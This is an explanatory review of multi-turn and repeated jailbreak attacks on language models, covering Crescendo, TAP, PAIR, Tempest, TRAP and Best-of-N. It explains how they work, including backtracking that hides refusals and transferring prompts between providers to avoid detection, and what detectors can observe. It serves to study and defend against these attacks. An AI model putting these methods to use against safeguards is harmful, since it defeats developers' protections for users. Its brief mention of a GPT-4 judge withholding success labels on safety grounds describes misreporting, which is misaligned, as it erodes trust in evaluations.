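# Tree of Attacks with Pruning, repeated-question attacks, and whether jailbreak defences transfer between strategies

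## What a multi-turn attack is and what a detector can see

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks with refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers (FAR.AI, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). Many jailbreaks try to get past these safeguards with one message. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply, so no single message has to state the harmful request in full.

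The most studied multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced at Microsoft in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Researchers have since built defences using Crescendo as their test case. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) trained a detector, a classifier that scores a conversation for signs of attack, only on Crescendo conversations. They say their immediate next step is to find out whether it also works on two other strategies: Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model drafts and sorts many versions of a request, and repeated-question attacks, in which the attacker keeps asking. The answer depends partly on how much of each attack reaches the detector.

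### Who takes part and how success is scored

An automated attack has three roles, usually all filled by language models. An attacker writes messages to the target, the model under attack, and a judge scores whether the target's reply fulfils the harmful request. In Ozmen and Majumdar's experiments, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, attacked four targets, and a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored every reply between 0 and 1. An attack counted as a success as soon as a reply scored above 0.8. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as both attacker and judge, and it was also one of their targets.

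Judges make mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a reply had completed the task but did not record a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues therefore added a Secondary Judge, which checks the first judge's explanation for this kind of reasoning, and they read the highest-scoring replies themselves. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that its automatic scorers did not always match its definition of success, and included five Crescendo attacks carried out by hand to be sure they met it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a panel of five judges and counts a jailbreak only when four of them agree.

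The choice of judge can determine an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same kinds of attack in several ways. Attacks that put the request into a language with little training data had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the replies.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to fulfil within its budget. The rate depends on the budget as much as on the judge. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks from the AdvBench benchmark. Against GPT-4, the average success rate across runs was 56.2%, but at least one run succeeded for 49 of the 50 tasks, or 98%. The higher figure matters more for an attacker who can try ten times.

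### Crescendo step by step

Crescendo opens with a harmless question on a subject related to the goal, which the attacker model knows and the target does not. Each later message builds on the target's last reply and asks for a little more, such as more detail on one item in a list or the same material in another form. The attacker's wording can stay vague because the target has already supplied the content it refers to. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) compares this with the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one.

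A small experiment by Russinovich and colleagues shows how much an attack can depend on its earlier turns. The attacker's mild goal was to get Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The attacker asked for a short history of profanity, then for a history of the word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". The researchers measured compliance as the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which is how this model tends to open a refusal. After both earlier turns, the final message had a 99.9% chance of success. Without the opening question, the chance fell to 17.3%. When the attacker kept both earlier turns but replaced "it" with the word itself in the final message, the chance fell below 1%.

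This last result is the most interesting for detection because the message a filter would most easily recognise is also the one that fails. However, it comes from a single task on a model from 2023, and the size of the effect may well differ on other tasks and models.

Crescendomation, the tool Russinovich and colleagues used to automate the attack, has an additional evaluator that checks each of the target's replies for a refusal or a triggered content filter. If the evaluator finds one, the tool backtracks. It deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it, marked as refused, in the attacker model's notes. The attacker model then writes a new version, which the target receives with no record of the old one. How much backtracking helps depends on the task. Against GPT-4, one political misinformation task succeeded in every run without backtracking, while a hate-speech task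 proved difficult without it.

The tool allows ten backtracks and, by default, ten rounds. In the published algorithm, every backtrack uses up a round, so at the default settings no refusal remains in the target's conversation. A detector that looks for users who persist after a refusal would find nothing there. Ozmen and Majumdar allow eight turns and only two backtracks, so later refusals can stay in the record, but the conversations they analyse omit the exchanges deleted by backtracking.

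After each reply that is not a refusal, the judge scores how far the target has fulfilled the task, and the attacker model uses the score to guide its next message. The attack ends when the judge marks it successful or the budget runs out. Russinovich and colleagues report that the minimum number of turns is below five for most tasks.

### Turns, queries and conversations

A query is one request sent to the target model, whether it continues a conversation or starts a new one. The model keeps no memory between requests, so chat software generally sends the whole conversation so far with each new message. Ten queries can therefore be one conversation of ten turns, where each query includes all the earlier turns, or ten separate conversations of one turn each. "Ten attempts" in a paper could mean either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends that every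 multi-turn protocol state its maximum number of turns and whether the conversation starts afresh between trials.

An attacker can repeat a request in three places:

- inside one conversation, where every earlier try stays in the target's context;
- across separate conversations, where the target meets each try as if it were the first;
- in the attacker's own notes, where the attacker model writes drafts and discards them before sending anything.

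Backtracking falls somewhere between these, because the provider received the refused question as a query but the question no longer appears in the conversation. The table shows what each type of detector can see.

| What the detector reads | Repetition inside one conversation | Repetition across conversations | Repetition in the attacker's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last message | One step, often harmless by itself | One complete request, with no sign of earlier tries | The one version that the attacker kept |
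| Whole conversation | The full sequence, minus any deleted exchanges | One request and one reply | The version sent, with no trace of the drafts |
| Reply | Harmful content, once the attack has worked | A refusal, or the one answer that complies | The answer to the version sent |
| Internal activations | The model's state after it has processed all earlier turns | The model's state after a single request | The model's state after the version sent |
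| Account history | Every turn, and deleted ones too if the provider logs all queries | The whole series, if it comes from one account | Every version sent, but no unsent draft |

Reading only the last message takes little compute, and most runtime defences work this way, according to Ozmen and Majumdar. This approach is poorly suited to Crescendo, whose messages are designed to be harmless individually. It may work much better against repeated questions, since each message can contain the entire request. A detector that reads the whole conversation can also see the sequence of messages that Crescendo relies on, but it gains nothing if the attacker opens a new conversation for every try.

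A filter on replies has the advantage that it does not have to recognise the attack strategy. In the manual Crescendo tests, Google's Gemini service sometimes produced forbidden text that an output filter then caught. But such a filter can act only once harmful text exists, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that some harms, particularly misinformation, are hard to identify from the text.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A detector that reads them needs access to the model's internals, so in practice only the model's developer or someone running an open model can use one. Activations reflect the earlier turns of a conversation, because the model has processed those turns, but they contain no information about other conversations.

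Only the account's history links separate conversations, but an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts, and repetition is also common in innocent use. Russinovich and colleagues liken backtracking to editing or regenerating a question in ChatGPT, which ordinary users do when an answer disappoints them. In a query log, a backtrack would appear as two requests that differ only in their last message, but a user correcting a typo would produce the same pattern.

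### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector rates every conversation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious conversations, and someone tests it on three attacks and four harmless conversations.

| Rank | Conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | 0.9 |
| 2 | Harmless | 0.8 |
| 3 | Attack | 0.7 |
| 4 | Harmless | 0.5 |
| 5 | Attack | 0.4 |
| 6 | Harmless | 0.3 |
| 7 | Harmless | 0.1 |

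AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With $m$ attacks scored $a_i$ and $n$ harmless conversations scored $h_j$, and no ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i > h_j].$$

Three attacks and four harmless conversations make twelve pairs. The attack at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless conversations, the attack at 0.7 scores higher than three, and the attack at 0.4 scores higher than two. The attack therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing would average 0.5, and a detector that scored every attack above every harmless conversation would reach 1.0.

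AUROC describes only the ranking, so an operator must also choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third attack but raises the false positive rate to 50%, while the AUROC stays at 0.75.

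On a real service, the false positive rate often matters more than the AUROC because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service receives a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks, a detector that catches every attack with a 1% false positive rate raises 10,100 alarms, of which 10,000 are false.

The meaning of a detector's AUROC also depends on which cases make up the two classes. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar use successful Crescendo attacks as the positive cases and failed ones as the negative cases. Their data contain no harmless conversations. The AUROC therefore measures how well the detector predicts whether an attack will work, but doesn't show how often it would flag an ordinary user.

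### How exposed current models are

The broadest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the networking company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
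|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The last row runs against the expected pattern, as do the results for Amazon's two other models, whose multi-turn rates were each more than 34 percentage points below their single-turn rates. A model's single-turn rate, whether low or high, is therefore a weak guide to how well it resists attacks in conversation. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative and not causal, so the gap between the columns cannot be attributed to additional turns alone.

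They also break down the multi-turn results by strategy. Cisco's summary of the study names five families of strategy: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting a task into parts, and Crescendo. Crescendo had the lowest average success rate across all the models (20.04%), and role-play had the highest (29.89%). Within each family, however, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. The five families don't include TAP or simply repeating a question.

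The absolute figures warrant caution. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they were known to work, and Conley and Chang did not re-examine the success labels that came with the data. The models were also tested without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add. Some separate evidence on finished products comes from the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators tested four consumer chatbots. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four refused at first but later complied after a mix of techniques that included Crescendo-like sequences.

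Newer models appear to be harder to break, at least in the areas that developers guard most closely. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance of breaking a model in one attempt to get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks. An attacker who can try more than once has better odds.

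## How Tree of Attacks with Pruning works

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses language models to choose each request an attacker sends to a target model. One model drafts many versions of a harmful request. Another discards weak drafts and scores the target's replies to the rest. The best attempts become the starting point for the next round. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced TAP in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), building on a simpler attack called PAIR.

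### PAIR, a single chain of refinements

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method designed for attackers who can only send text to a model and read its replies. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the leading automated attack at the time, needed access to the model's weights and around 256,000 queries per harmful request, and its output was mostly gibberish. PAIR writes ordinary prose and often succeeds within a few dozen queries.

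One chain of PAIR works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the answer and the score, notes what went wrong, and writes a new version.

The chain stops when it succeeds or reaches its limit of $K$ steps, so $N$ parallel chains make at most $N \times K$ queries. Chao and colleagues found that many short chains worked better than a few long ones, and used 30 chains of three steps, or at most 90 queries. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% and Gemini Pro on 73%, but Llama 2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average.

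Mehrotra and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this design. Every chain starts from the same blank history, so many first drafts use nearly identical ideas. Most drafts also ask for something other than the original goal, which wastes queries. TAP uses branching to reduce the duplication and pruning to remove the off-topic drafts.

### The four steps of TAP

TAP builds a tree in which each node holds one prompt and the attacker model's notes on the attempts that led to it. Three settings control the tree's size. The branching factor $b$ is the number of new prompts the attacker model writes from each surviving node, the width $w$ is the largest number of nodes TAP keeps at the end of a round, and the depth $d$ is the largest number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

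1. **Branch.** For every surviving node, the attacker model reads the notes and writes $b$ new prompts.
2. **Prune off-topic drafts.** The judge, which Mehrotra and colleagues call the evaluator, compares each draft with the original goal. TAP deletes any draft that no longer asks for the same information, before the target sees it.
3. **Query and score.** TAP sends the remaining drafts to the target, and the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the attack.
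4. **Prune weak attempts.** If more than $w$ nodes remain, TAP keeps the $w$ with the highest scores.

PAIR is the special case in which $b = 1$ and neither pruning step takes place.

The off-topic check saves queries and also determines which prompts a defender will see. The judge has classified every prompt that reaches the target as a request for the harmful information, though the request may be set inside a story or use milder words. A harmless opening question like those Crescendo uses would fail the check, and TAP would delete it.

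### How many queries an attack takes

Mehrotra and colleagues set $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The first round can send 4 prompts and the second 16, of which TAP keeps 10. Each of the eight remaining rounds can then send 40. The largest possible total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b \cdot \min(b^{i}, w) = 4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340.$$

The paper gives a looser limit of $w \times b \times d = 400$ queries per request. TAP used far fewer, averaging 28.8 against GPT-4 and 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus, the highest average for any target.

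These averages include failed attacks. Against Llama 2, TAP failed on 48 of 50 requests but averaged only 66.4 queries, so even failed attacks ended well below the limit on average. The most likely reason is the off-topic check, which can remove most of a round's drafts. A provider looking for TAP in its logs should expect a few dozen related requests, not several hundred.

### What the experiments found

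The main experiment used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. An open model, Vicuna 13B, wrote the prompts, and GPT-4 was the judge.

| Target | TAP success rate | TAP mean queries | PAIR success rate | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
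| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR on GPT-4, but in the full results that figure belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

All of these targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are outdated. They are still useful for comparing the two methods, although the query budgets may not have been equal. PAIR averaged 60.0 queries on Llama 2 without succeeding, which suggests that it stopped at 60, while TAP could use up to 340. The larger budget may have helped TAP against Claude 3 Opus, where it used about twice as many queries as PAIR. It can't explain the results on the three GPT-4 models, where TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries.

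Mehrotra and colleagues also tested both methods on 123 new requests, generated after they had finished most of their other experiments. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 for 89% of these, compared with 60% for PAIR. This result makes it less likely that they had tuned TAP to the first 50 requests. However, a language model wrote the new requests as variants of the old ones, so the second test is not fully independent.

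To see which parts of TAP matter, they removed branching and off-topic pruning in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |

A version of TAP without branching sends far fewer queries per run, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times for each request and counted a success if any run worked. Its success rate was still 36 percentage points lower than TAP's. This suggests that restarting is a poor substitute for branching, probably because every run starts with an empty history, while TAP's branches soon have different histories to build on.

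Without off-topic pruning, TAP needed about two and a half times as many queries (described in the paper's text as "nearly twice"), and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points, or six requests out of 50. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic drafts can fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones. They also found that a draft is more likely to go off topic if the one before it did.

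The second pruning step may matter much less. In another test, the judge could only answer yes or no instead of scoring from 1 to 10. Every failed attempt therefore had the same score, and TAP's choice of which ten to keep was arbitrary. The success rate was 86%, slightly higher than with the full scale. At least against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP seems to work mainly by trying varied, on-topic prompts, and ranking the failures seems to help little. A defender therefore can't count on successive replies in a TAP attack becoming steadily more compliant.

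### Targets behind Llama Guard

Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the main experiment after placing Llama Guard, a classifier Meta built from Llama 2 7B, between the target and the attacker. Llama Guard classified each prompt and reply as a pair. If the pair was classified as unsafe, the attacker received a standard refusal instead of the reply.

| Target | TAP success rate, unguarded | TAP success rate, guarded | Mean queries, unguarded | Mean queries, guarded |
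|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 16.2 | 50.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 78% | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 116.2 | 107.9 |

The filter made a clear difference for PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus but very little difference for the GPT-4 models, although attacks on GPT-4o took three times as many queries. TAP treats a blocked reply like any other refusal and keeps searching until an attack gets past both the target and the filter.

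A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score for harmfulness and Llama Guard still classed it as safe. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human annotators, Llama Guard missed 47% of the replies that the annotators considered jailbreaks. The experiment therefore shows that TAP could get harmful replies past one early filter, but not how it would perform against a better one.

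The comparison with PAIR in this experiment is hard to interpret. Adding the filter cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 60% to 39%, a much larger drop than TAP's. But against Llama 2 with the filter, PAIR failed on 96% of requests while averaging only 15.7 queries. That average would be far higher if every failed run had used its full budget of 60, so some of PAIR's attacks on the filtered models appear to have stopped early.

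### How far to trust the judge

TAP uses the same judge model to decide when to stop the attack and whether it succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrongly classified a reply as a jailbreak in 13% of cases and never missed a real one. Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. They found 88% agreement, with a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 7%.

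Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which attack had produced them. The results changed considerably:

| Target | TAP, judged by GPT-4 | TAP, judged by humans | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |

TAP remained ahead of PAIR on every target, but its lead on GPT-4 shrank from 30 points to 14. For PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, humans found more successes than the GPT-4 judge did, which is hard to reconcile with a judge that never misses a success.

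A poor judge can also make the attack fail. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge repeatedly marked failed attempts as successful, so the attacks stopped too soon, after 4.4 queries on average. A low success rate for TAP can therefore result from a weak judge, even when the target is vulnerable.

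### One request per conversation

In TAP's pseudocode, the target's reply depends only on the current prompt, and the "conversation history" belongs to the attacker model. The attacker model is told that the target has no knowledge of earlier exchanges. PAIR's target also responds "without context or history" (Chao et al.).

As published, TAP sends the target many related requests, each in a new single-turn conversation, so there is no escalating dialogue. The attacker model can still write prompts that wrongly assume an earlier exchange. In one attack that Mehrotra and colleagues reproduce, the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to continue a story from earlier, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been given the story, generated one.

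PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, groups TAP with its multi-turn attacks, so it is important to check whether an implementation carries the target's earlier replies forward within each branch. If it does, it produces real conversations, and a detector's results on it are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on the published algorithm. Anyone who tests a Crescendo detector on TAP should state which version they used.

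When each attempt starts a fresh conversation, the attack appears to a detector as repetition across conversations, and every message contains the whole request in some disguise. The attempts are also similar in meaning, and a defence that links related requests can use that similarity.

Mehrotra and colleagues tried prompts that had worked on one model on others. Of 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. An attacker can therefore search on one company's model and send only the finished prompt to another's, so the second company's records would show a single request rather than the series of attempts.

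### Tree search over whole conversations

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, moved the tree search into the conversation. (They state that an AI system made the main intellectual contribution to the work.) Each node in Tempest is a conversation so far. At every turn the attacker model writes several possible next messages, and the target answers each one with that branch's earlier turns in view. The judge gives each reply $m_i$ a score $\gamma(m_i)$ from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. Tempest ranks the branches by their running totals,

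$$\Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma(m_i),$$

and keeps the best. A branch with scores of 2, 3 and 4 has a total of 9, so it ranks above a branch with two refusals and a 7. This favours conversations in which the target gives way a little at each turn.

If the target reveals part of the harmful content, Tempest's attacker model uses that fragment in later messages. Tempest also makes tactics that succeed in one branch available to all the others.

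Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with at most five turns per conversation. It succeeded for 97% of requests on GPT-4 with an average of 48.2 queries, and for 92% on Llama 3.1 70B with an average of 51.8. In the same test, Crescendo succeeded for 31.7% of requests on GPT-4 with one attempt of six queries, and for 70.9% with ten attempts totalling 60 queries.

Most of Tempest's advantage seems to come from exploring several branches at once. Its success rate on GPT-4 was 41% with one branch, between the single-attempt rates of Crescendo and GOAT, another conversational attack (46.6%), and 97% with five branches. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper defines success in two ways. One requires a reply with a score of 10, while the other also accepts a conversation whose total score passes a threshold, so several partial answers could count as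 a jailbreak.

Unlike with TAP, a conversation detector can examine several turns of a Tempest attack. Tempest also leaves a pattern across conversations because branches from the same node begin with identical turns and then diverge, similar to when Crescendo backtracks.

### The December 2025 replication

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) ran a modified version of Tempest against ten newer models, using up to six branches of up to five turns on the same 100 requests. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks.

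| Model | Success rate | Mean turns per request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 11.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 |

No conversation could exceed five turns, so averages above five must add up turns from several branches. Five of the ten models were jailbroken within one or two turns on average, and against Mistral Large 3 the first message was nearly always enough. For these five models, the results mostly show a weakness to single prompts, although Young presents them as evidence of vulnerability to multi-turn attacks. A detector that looks for gradual escalation would have had almost no escalation to detect.

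The standard Kimi model complied with 97% of requests, while the version with extended reasoning, which works through a problem before it answers, complied with 42%. Young plausibly attributes the drop to the reasoning, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and differences in their training could also have contributed. Young also cites other studies in which extended reasoning made models less safe, particularly when an attack targeted the reasoning.

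The judging is a weakness here too. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. On 500 conversations, its verdicts matched those of Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's classifier, 78.8% of the time. In most of the disagreements, DeepSeek labelled the conversation a jailbreak and Llama Guard did not. If Llama Guard was right, the success rates are too high, though Young calls this a conservative bias that strengthens the findings. None of the ten models is a closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

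### Learning which strategies work

TAP builds a new tree of prompts for each harmful request and then discards it. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) instead keeps one permanent tree of 164 general strategies, such as role-play or encoding the request, and learns over many requests which ones work best on a given target.

To choose a strategy, TRAP starts at the root and picks one branch at each level. Every option $a$ has a preference $H(a)$, and TRAP's learned policy selects it with probability

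$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_{c} e^{H(c)}},$$

where $c$ runs over the options at that level. TRAP also makes 10% of its choices at random so that it continues to explore. It then writes a prompt that follows the chosen strategy, often borrowing from prompts that have worked before, and sends it to the target. If the result is better than usual, the preferences along the chosen path rise:

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(1 - \pi(a)).$$

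Here $R$ is the reward, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of past rewards, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The reward is based mainly on the judge's score, and choices near the root receive a smaller share of it than the final choice of strategy.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh allowed TRAP ten prompts for each of the 520 requests in AdvBench. It succeeded on 45.6% to 97.9% of requests for six models and on none for GPT-OSS 120B. TAP succeeded on 0% to 31.9% for the same seven models, far below its original results. Newer models may be harder for TAP to break, but this experiment isn't enough to establish that because the judge also changed.

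This comparison also calls for caution because the two attacks had unequal query budgets and TRAP learned from the same judge that decided the final results. Measured against human labels, that judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on jailbreaks and on other replies) was 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the judge TAP normally uses and 0.92 for the best judge tested. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored a sample of replies with nine judges, no attack came first under all of them.

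The benefit of the tree itself is also modest. In a test on 52 requests, the tree did better than a flat list of the same 36 strategies on five of the six models that TRAP could break, but on four of those five the margin was one request.

The best strategies vary by target, which is the more useful finding for a defender. Hiding the request inside other text ranked first of eight families on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A detector built from successful attacks on one model could therefore receive a quite different mix of attacks on another, even when the attacker uses the same program. TRAP also sends every attack as a single prompt, including those based on multi-turn tactics, so it gives a conversation detector no more to analyse than TAP does.

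GPT-OSS 120B resisted every single-prompt attack in this experiment, including TAP, but Young's version of Tempest succeeded against it for 73% of requests. The two experiments used different requests and judges, and Tempest sent the model about 80 queries per request, while TAP was limited to ten. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model that resists single prompts may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can build on its replies.

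## How repeated-question attacks work

The term "repeated-question attack" has no settled definition, and Ozmen and Majumdar do not give one. Researchers have studied at least three forms, mostly under other names:

- resampling, in which the attacker sends the same request in one new conversation after another;
- persistence, in which the attacker repeats the request inside one conversation after the target has refused it;
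- restatement, in which the attacker asks for the same thing in other words, in the same conversation or a new one.

Resampling repeats a question across separate conversations, while persistence repeats it within one. Restatement can be done either way, and TAP is an elaborate version of it that uses new conversations. Anyone who reports that a detector catches "repeated questions" therefore needs to say which form they tested.

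Repeating a prompt inside a single message is a different practice, meant to improve accuracy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that doubling the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none when models answered without reasoning first. This is probably because the models process text from left to right, so they can use a prompt's later words to interpret its early ones only in the second copy. An earlier experiment, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeated a question up to five times in one prompt and found no significant gain. Ozmen and Majumdar cite the 2025 result as background on how models behave, not as an attack.

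### The arithmetic of independent tries

Suppose the target fulfils a certain request with probability $p$ each time the attacker sends it in a new conversation, and no try affects the next. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 63.6\%$. A model that refuses a request 98 times in 100 will more likely than not comply at least once in 35 tries, and has a 95% chance of doing so in 149.

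The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, 50 tries against a model that never complies will produce a measured success rate of 39.5%. Experiments with many tries therefore need a much more accurate judge than experiments with a single try.

Benchmarks report an average over many requests, and that average rises more slowly when $p$ differs between requests. The table compares two imaginary sets of 100 requests with the same average success rate on the first try.

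| Tries | All 100 requests at 2% | 10 requests at 19.1%, 90 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 14.4% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 26.3% |

In the mixed set, the ten weak requests succeed almost immediately, and further successes must come from the 90 that hardly ever work. Any mixture of different values of $p$ gives a lower success rate after several tries than a uniform set with the same average, because $1-(1-p)^k$ is a concave function of $p$. A single-try success rate is therefore not enough to predict the success rate after 50 tries.

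An evaluator who has stored several replies to each request can calculate the effect of more tries directly. If $s$ of $M$ stored replies are jailbreaks, the chance that a random choice of $N$ includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{M-s}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If two of ten replies are jailbreaks, a random choice of three includes at least one with probability $1 - 56/120 = 53.3\%$. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this probability over all requests, and cautions that it describes an attacker's chances only if the tries differ. Either the wording of the request has to vary, or the target or its defences must have a random element. If the same prompt always gets the same answer, 50 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

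### Best-of-N and newer measurements

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) turned resampling into an automated attack. The program randomly alters the request before each try and stops at the first success. For text requests, it changes individual characters. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), success in the original experiments grew roughly as a power law in the number of tries, which would let evaluators extrapolate from small experiments to large ones.

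*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the power law is clean. Averaging over requests with different values of $p$ is enough to produce this kind of slow growth. For example, if $p$ follows a Beta distribution with first parameter $a$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly as $k^{-a}$. Other researchers had reported that growth becomes exponential after very many tries. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the datasets, which is plausible because a finite list has a hardest request, and once only a few requests like it remain, failures decline exponentially. Extrapolations to thousands of tries therefore depend heavily on a few difficult requests.

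The successful prompts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* were also unreliable. When the researchers sent each one another 100 times, it produced a harmful reply on average in only 30% of tries for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. The researchers concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than finding prompts that reliably cause harm. Still, 30% is probably well above the success rate of a typical first try, so some altered prompts must have been more effective than others.

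More recent work measures how often a refusal changes when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For 32% of the prompts, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. When a different judge classified the responses, the figure was 27.3%.

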